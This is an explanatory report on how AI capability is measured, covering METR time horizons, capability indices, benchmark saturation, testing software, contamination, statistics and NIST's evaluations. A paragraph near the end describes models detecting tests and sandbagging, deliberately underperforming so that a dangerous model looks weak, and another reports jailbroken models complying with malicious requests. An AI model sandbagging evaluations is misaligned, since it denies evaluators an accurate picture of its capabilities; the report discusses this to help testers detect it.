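METR's time horizon measures task difficulty in hours of human work rather than in an abstract unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as a way to express what AI systems can do in human terms. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes it as item response theory with human time as an external measure of difficulty.

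The measurement starts with people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, of which there are usually only a few. For 29% of the tasks in the version that Nguyen and Fithian studied, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

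ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and a and b are constants that METR estimates for each model. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b). With a = 4 and b = 0.5:

50% time horizon = 2^(4/0.5) = 2⁸ = 256 minutes

80% time horizon = 2^((4 − 1.39)/0.5) ≈ 37 minutes

Requiring 80% reliability cuts this model's horizon by a factor of seven, from more than four hours to just over half an hour. The ratio is similar for real models, so a horizon figure is of little use without its success rate.

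METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI system can work alone, as people often assume. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

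Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, on a largely software-based set of tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

### Why the measurement is getting harder

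When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test gives little evidence of where the model's limit is. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to the suite being nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours on that suite was unreliable.

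Near the limit, results also depend more on how METR analyses them. METR had made a mistake with the penalty that keeps its fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons by less, according to a METR research note (2026).

Longer tasks would help, but a task that takes a skilled person a week is expensive to time even once, so METR more often has to estimate how long it takes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in these times matters. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because if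 every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the doubling time would not change. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are and recent progress would look too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

Time horizons at higher reliability are even harder to measure. METR calculated in January 2026 that a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Very long horizons are also hard to measure, because most work that takes months involves other people and METR's tasks don't.

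The November update also covers tasks that a program cannot score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks, but these results depend on a few experts' judgement, so they are slower to collect and easier to dispute.

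METR measures progress with its own index, the MCI, as well as the time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues describe the modelling behind the index in an appendix to the update.

### How much better is "twice as good"?

Saying that one model is "twice as capable" as another has no meaning until someone says which scale they are using and why. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have ECI scores of 130 and 150, so GPT-5 appears 15% better. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they score 1.81 and 2.65, which makes GPT-5 46% better. The paper's formula for converting capability into a time horizon gives GPT-5 a horizon 22 times as long. All three comparisons use the same kind of evidence.

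One might hope that differences between scores are more solid than ratios, but they depend on a choice as well. Define a new capability X = e^C and a new difficulty Y = e^D. The formula for the expected score becomes:

Expected score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α)

The new scale and the original make exactly the same prediction for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could show that one is right and the other wrong. Yet the frontier advanced by a steady 0.55 units a year on the original scale, while on the new one it grows by a factor of 1.73 every year, so each year's gain is larger than the last.

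The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ for this reason. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the spacing between scores comes from the statistical model. The essay also argues that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure, so the 2024 acceleration seen in both the ECI and the time horizon could be a shared artefact.

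Epoch AI concedes that absolute ECI scores mean nothing alone, but says that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In the formula, this means that equal gains multiply the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor. With a slope of 3, a gain of 0.23 units doubles the odds, taking a model from 50% to 67%, and a second gain of the same size takes it to 80%. This is a good reason to prefer the original scale for describing test results, but it doesn't show that equal gains are equally useful, dangerous or hard to achieve. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed therefore describes speed on a particular scale.

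Human time can be compared in ratios, since two hours is twice one hour, but difficulty need not rise by a fixed amount each time a task's length doubles. METR's formula assumes a fixed increase. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used data from 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their version also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

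This mostly affects how to interpret past progress. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the progress in the years after its release was less impressive than METR's chart suggests, but current models are far beyond the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. They recommend repeating the check whenever METR adds longer tasks, because the curve may not stay straight.

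Rescaling can't change which of two models ranks higher, so someone who only wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one, or about as good as a competitor's, can ignore the argument about intervals.

### Is there one general ability to measure?

Giving each model a single score makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, which they generally do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the formula accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on each benchmark with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

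The paper's comparison with METR's data is stronger evidence, because METR's tasks were not part of the index. The researchers fitted a relation between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested, then tried it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. Of the 38 individual benchmarks, 18 had enough data for the same test, and the median benchmark explained 62%. The index evidently measures something that its separate benchmarks measure less well. But the index's benchmarks and METR's tasks both lean towards technical work, so the result shows less about law, teaching or management.

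The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models do better than their capability scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models show roughly the opposite pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who looked for the smallest number of factors behind essentially the same scores. Two factors explained most of the variation. One was close to general capability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

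Whether one score is enough depends on the models being compared. The data range from models that struggle with common-sense questions to models that solve competition mathematics. Almost every skill improved together over that range, so a general factor was bound to explain most of the variation. Specialisation matters more among the leading models. The ten best models in late 2025 spanned 0.2 units, a gap that changes the expected score on a benchmark with a slope of 3 by at most 15 percentage points. A developer's emphasis on coding could easily change a model's score on a coding test by more than that.

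Epoch AI also acknowledges that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field, such as cybersecurity. It therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the ECI. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. A model gets a score in one of these fields only if it has results between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks, so a very strong model can be difficult to place when the tests are too easy.

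A single general score therefore seems justified for tracking the field over years, but the separate skills matter more when choosing between close competitors or judging a particular danger.

### Test tasks and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the link between benchmarks and real work is much weaker than the trend lines suggest. He compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply company estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

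Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's tests. Kinniment and colleagues' highest measurement for public models in November was 27 hours at 50% success. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* puts 80% horizons at about a seventh of 50% horizons for recent Claude models. If that ratio holds on the new tasks, 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to a little under 4 hours at 80%, far less than 26.7 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks and dates differ, but METR's figure would still be nearly 20 times OpenAI's.

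METR had expected a large difference. It warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. Its timings come from people new to the task, so a two-hour task might take a new hire two hours but would take less time for a colleague who knew the code. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. On that view, a 20-fold gap reflects the choice of tasks, and the software measurements can still be correct, but they are a bad basis for claims about how much of a job AI can take over.

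Naam's essay lists three objections from critics: the ECI may not be the best measure to extrapolate from, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal. If nobody could have completed 15% of the tasks, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. In the earlier example, that would cut the 80% time horizon from 37 minutes to between 5 and 6, with no change in the model.

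Hong's test at Epoch AI used real tasks from the organisation's own work, so it required no extrapolation. None of the six models tested, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The test covers one small organisation with its own standard, but the result agrees with METR's finding that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement.

Naam also reports a more serious challenge: OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. If real work were harder than test tasks by a fixed factor, both horizons would double at the same rate. Slower growth in the internal horizon would mean that progress on benchmarks is carrying over to real work less and less. Four months of figures from one company are too few to establish that, and the same pattern could have appeared if staff had changed the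 kind of work they gave the models.

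## Why are individual benchmark scores hard to compare?

Two benchmark scores are comparable only if both models took the same version of the test, with equivalent software and budgets, and answered enough questions that the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Published scores often fail at least one of these conditions. A statistical index can outlast any single test, but it uses the same published scores, so it has some of the same faults.

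### Saturation and faulty questions

MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stopped separating the best models after about four years. When it came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-2 scored 32.4%, while guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, as Lee reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect model shouldn't score much above 93%. If GPT-4.1 missed all the faulty questions, only about 3% of the exam was left to distinguish it from a perfect model. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

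Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to last longer. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for it, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them unpublished. At the launch in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2%. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, which has 50 harder problems. Most of the contributors were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a piece of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a program can check. The best score was then about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. It also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

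The 5% and the 97.6% come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch AI released a revision in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If the right answer had been marked wrong on all 19 of those problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original 50. Even in that worst case, the early 5% would correspond to about 8% on sound problems, so the corrections explain very little of the rise. They matter much more when comparing two strong models if one of them was tested on the old version.

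Scores near the top also depend on very few problems. Epoch AI normally leaves out the two Tier 4 problems it has made public, so a score of 97.6% means 40 of 41 problems solved. Claude Fable 5 scores 90.2% in henry's article and 87.8% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a difference of one problem.

The usual remedy for a saturated test is a harder one, but the new test can easily start out too hard. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models Epoch AI tested, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all scored zero, so the new test can't rank those four either.

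### The software and budget around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in as few actions as possible. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard testing software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes the first figure from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), and Faisal reports the second in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

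The details are clearest for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Adapted software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
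| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard software, the same model can score from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort, and it does worse with a little reasoning than with none. Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapted software.

OpenAI had already worked out the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard software threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3%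 to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to have a common set-up, but a common set-up can still favour some models. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the software discards that reasoning. But if every company brings its own software, the score measures the software too. ARC Prize now publishes both results because they measure different things. Testing this way is expensive, and the costs ARC Prize lists for the 12 runs in the table add up to about $360,000.

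The budget can matter as much as the software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the series, within the $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Tools also make a difference. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that ChatGPT Agent, the only model that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved.

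A fixed budget makes scores comparable, but the limit can go out of date. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it, then retested only a selection of recent strong models. A fixed budget also doesn't show what a model could do with a larger one. On the Erdős problems, each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in a run that cost roughly $20,000. It solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied software, and the cheapest of those solutions cost $363. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch AI keeps the official score at two, which other testers can reproduce.

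Even an unreliable connection can change a score. Gemini 3 Pro got 19% on the original Tier 4, but three of the 48 private problems counted as wrong only because the connection to Google's servers kept failing. If the model had solved all three, it would have scored 25%.

### Contamination

A model may do well on a test because it saw the answers in training. Questions and solutions spread online as people discuss them, and developers collect much of their training text from the web. Many tests also start with material that is already public. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 38% reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. It also describes a slower kind of contamination, in which developers keep whatever methods raise the score on a popular test and gradually specialise in that test, even if no model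 ever sees the questions.

Benchmark authors can put a "canary string", a unique piece of text, in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. A model that can reproduce the string probably trained on the files. The string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it. Another check is to test models on new questions of the same kind. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, scores dropped significantly. Bean and colleagues consider this likely evidence of contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data. Training on similar problems can also raise a score, as it did for the Llama Team's 8B model on GSM8K.

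The size of a fall on new questions isn't a clean measure of contamination, because the new questions may be harder. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that its models had learned about those flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws that were at most three months old:

| Model | ExploitBench | New version |
|---|---|---|
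| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Contamination may explain some of the drop, but the new scores may also reflect a stricter standard than the original test's. OpenAI describes them as rates of "arbitrary code execution", meaning that the attacker can run any program on the target. Whatever the cause, the original test understated the difference between the two models because Astra had hit the test's ceiling.

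FrontierMath allows a better comparison, between problems of the same kind that OpenAI could and couldn't study. OpenAI funded the benchmark and, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains, owns its 300 original questions. Epoch AI withholds some of the solutions from OpenAI and, in Tier 4, some of the problems too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

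| Problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the one in Tier 4 is in the opposite direction from what contamination would cause. This is mildly reassuring, but the check isn't very sensitive. Solutions to only 53 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 were withheld, so contamination would have had to inflate the score by about 15 points to stand out clearly from chance.

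Keeping questions private is the main remedy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, says that ARC Prize recognises record scores only on its private and semi-private tasks. One drawback is that outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. In FrontierMath's case, OpenAI, which had access to much of the benchmark, found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI then began the audit that led to the June revision.

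Private questions can also leak during testing, since a tester normally has to send them to the developer's servers. Epoch AI avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2 by running the model through another hosting company. That company's service failed so often that Epoch AI could use only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3, which made the score less precise.

The Erdős set is public, but nobody knew a solution to any of its problems when Epoch AI chose them. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This takes little work, but it leaves fewer problems in the test over time.

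### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its authors could have asked. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample of questions to another, is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 70% on 100 questions:

SE = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

The 95% range is about two standard errors either way, from 61% to 79%. Because both scores vary, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Two models would therefore need to be about 13 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. Many leaderboards rank models on gaps of one or two points.

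In OpenAI's launch table, six leading models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. By the same formula, a gap between two models at this level would need to be about 4.5 points to be statistically significant. The highest and lowest scores are only 3.4 points apart, so they don't establish how the models rank.

Testers can compare two models more precisely if they know which questions each one got right. Suppose two models score 70% and 76% on the same 100 questions. They differ on only ten questions, and the higher-scoring model gets eight of those right. The standard error of the difference is then about 3 points, instead of the 6 points testers would get from the overall scores alone, because the 90 questions on which the models agree no longer add noise. This method takes almost no extra work, but it needs results for each question, which developers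 often don't publish.

Comparing models problem by problem also can't make a very small test reliable. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 40 and 36 problems out of 41. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did and four more, the difference could be due to chance. If two equally good models disagreed on four problems, there would be a one in eight chance that the same model solved all four.

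A model may also solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six of the 48 private problems (13%) but together solved eight (17%). Repeating a test and averaging the scores reduces this noise, but four runs cost four times as much and don't make the questions more representative. Some scores instead count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which is a different measure and rises with the number of attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

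Adding questions reduces the other kind of error, but slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Separating a 70% model from a 72% one by their total scores alone would take about 4,000 questions. That is feasible for a multiple-choice exam but not for Tier 4, where a single problem can take an expert weeks to write. Reporting the uncertainty takes much less work, yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

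### Does the test measure the ability in its name?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a test is meant to measure. A reasoning test may partly measure reading, memory or the ability to answer in the right format.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The papers came from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and were published between 2018 and 2024. Almost all had a weakness in at least one of the areas the experts examined. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

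Those percentages are approximate because usually only one reviewer judged each paper, and when two reviewers examined the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference. Still, some of the faults are concrete. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a test, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on AIME therefore doesn't show whether a model can handle awkward numbers.

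FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so two models can get the same mark for quite different mathematics. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three problems, all using correct assumptions that they hadn't properly justified. henry reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, has said that earlier models looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

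FrontierMath Erdős removes this shortcut by requiring a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. But the test also measures skill at writing Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a known result that Lean's library lacked. Models may therefore have failed some of the 68 problems because they couldn't translate a correct proof into Lean.

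A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software depends partly on how well it keeps notes for itself. ARC Prize defends this, arguing that a future system with human-like general intelligence should cope with those conditions. The score also depends on the number of actions taken, so although people can solve every game, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is therefore well above ordinary human performance at these games. ARC Prize doesn't regard it as proof of general intelligence, though, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

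Researchers can test validity statistically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning, such as MATH and FrontierMath, should agree with one another, and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities. The second condition is hard to meet with language models because newer models tend to improve at almost everything at once. Checking it properly means running many models on many tests. Writing a clear definition and analyzing the model's mistakes take less work, and both are on a checklist that Bean and colleagues wrote for benchmark authors. NIST also has guidance on such faults.

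### What developers choose to publish

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's score came from adapted software, while Sol's came from the standard software. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which shrinks its lead over Sol from 92 points to 55. A footnote to OpenAI's table mentions the adapted software but not the 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published both Astra scores the same day. But the summary table on ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 without naming the software.

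OpenAI says elsewhere in the same announcement that each score is the highest Astra got at any effort level. Picking the best of several noisy results pushes a score up slightly, and the best level may differ from one test to the next, so a customer using a single setting might not get every score in the table. But the table also shows Astra behind Claude Fable 5.1, by 57.2% to 65.0%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

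Independent testing reduces these problems, but it needs funding and often the developer's cooperation. Epoch AI had access to GPT-5.4 before its release, and xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, though Epoch AI kept control over what it published. Independent results can also be hard to reconcile with a company's own. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's o3 models on FrontierMath differed from OpenAI's, and Epoch AI said OpenAI may have used better software, more compute for each answer, or a different selection of problems.

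A benchmark score can be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently than in ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* advises developers to check whether a low score reflects a real limit, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). This matters most when a high score would lead to restrictions, because an evaluator could mistake a dangerous model for a weak one. The report recommends repeating tests with varied prompts and comparing results from different kinds of assessment. More realistic assessments, such as having novices attempt a simulated task with and without the model's help, need experts and take much longer than an automated benchmark.

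## What has NIST done to measure AI capability?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested AI models, combined the results into an overall capability score and drafted guidance for other testers. It has not issued a standard capability benchmark, and the current mandate of its AI centre does not require one. NIST, a measurement laboratory in the Department of Commerce, maintains reference standards for quantities such as time and mass and helps industry agree on technical standards. It has no general power to regulate, so companies mostly work with it by choice.

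### The AI centre and its mandate

NIST's AI unit began as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after Executive Order 14110, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The order directed NIST to start an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm. Nothing since has come as close to calling for a standard test, though the order did not call for a single general scale. It is no longer in force.

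The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart, according to the EA Crux Project website's *US AI Safety Institute*. It also drafted *Guidelines* (2024), which advises developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably to comply with the executive order that followed President Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence" (Croxton, 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*). NASA rushed to obey the same order (Dinner, 2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). Most of the center's published evaluations carry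 the name CAISI.

The centre's work has changed little despite its new name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks, which closely follow the list that SSTI, a science-policy organisation, reported in 2025. The centre develops guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, coordinates with other agencies, and represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

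NIST has added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since 2024, according to Knowledge Hub Media. It also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy.

The centre's budget is uncertain. EA Crux Project puts its first budget at $10 million. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, gives $55 million for the 2026 financial year, but that figure comes from a company blog and may include NIST's other AI work.

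### Face recognition: software tested on hidden photographs

NIST ran public tests of other technologies for decades before it had an AI centre. Its face recognition tests began in 2000 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test, and since 2017 developers have been able to enter at almost any time. A developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own computers. The developer never sees the test photographs, which come from visa applications, border crossings and police files. Entry is free and voluntary.

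In the simplest test, the program scores the similarity of two photographs and counts them as the same person if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but rejects more genuine ones, so a developer could lower either error rate by letting the other rise. NIST therefore sets each program's threshold so that they all wrongly match different people at the same rate, for instance once in a million comparisons. It then compares how often the programs fail to match two photographs of the same person.

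The tests gave governments independent results to use in choosing between products, and showed how fast the field was improving. In 2018 NIST tested 127 face recognition programs from 39 developers on a database of 26.6 million photographs. The best failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. The tests also exposed racial disparities that average accuracy had hidden. In 2019 NIST reported that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

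Several things made this possible. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, which can usually be found in government records. Agencies already held millions of suitable photographs, and NIST could run the programs on ordinary computers without help from the developers. The task also stayed much the same for twenty years, so results from different years could be compared meaningfully. Border agencies and police forces wanted the results, which gave companies a commercial reason to take part.

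### TREC: a shared task and pooled judging

Search engines were harder to test, because nobody had a list of the right answers. NIST and the defence research agency DARPA started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 to test them. NIST gives every research group the same documents and topics. Each group runs its own system and sends back a ranked list of documents for each topic.

People then have to decide which documents are relevant. The main search task in 1999 had about 528,000 documents and 50 topics, so judging every document for every topic would have taken about 26 million decisions. NIST instead pooled the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of the submitted runs. The lists overlapped so much that the average pool had about 1,700 documents, out of a possible 7,100. NIST's assessors judged only the pooled documents, which took about 87,000 decisions, and NIST treated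 the rest as irrelevant.

The shortcut is slightly unfair to later systems, which get no credit for good documents that all the earlier ones missed. In 1998 Ellen Voorhees of NIST had different assessors judge the same documents for relevance. They often disagreed, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. The judgements were therefore good enough to compare systems, even though the absolute scores depended on who made them.

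TREC produced document collections and judgements that researchers could reuse for years. Search systems roughly doubled in effectiveness during its first six years. In a 2010 economic study commissioned by NIST, RTI International credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. It is hard to know how much of that improvement would have happened without TREC.

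Unlike in the face recognition tests, groups in TREC ran their own software, so NIST had to trust them to follow the rules. But they had less reason to cheat than a company whose product launch depends on a benchmark score. The participants were mostly researchers who needed a collection that none of them could afford to build alone, and NIST barred them from using the results in advertising.

### CAISI's evaluations

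The evaluations CAISI has published since September 2025 all appear to be of Chinese models, with American ones as the comparison. This is because the Trump administration told CAISI in its 2025 strategy, America's AI Action Plan, to study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them.

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. The differences in security were larger. When tested with a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's announcement did not combine these results into an overall capability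 score.

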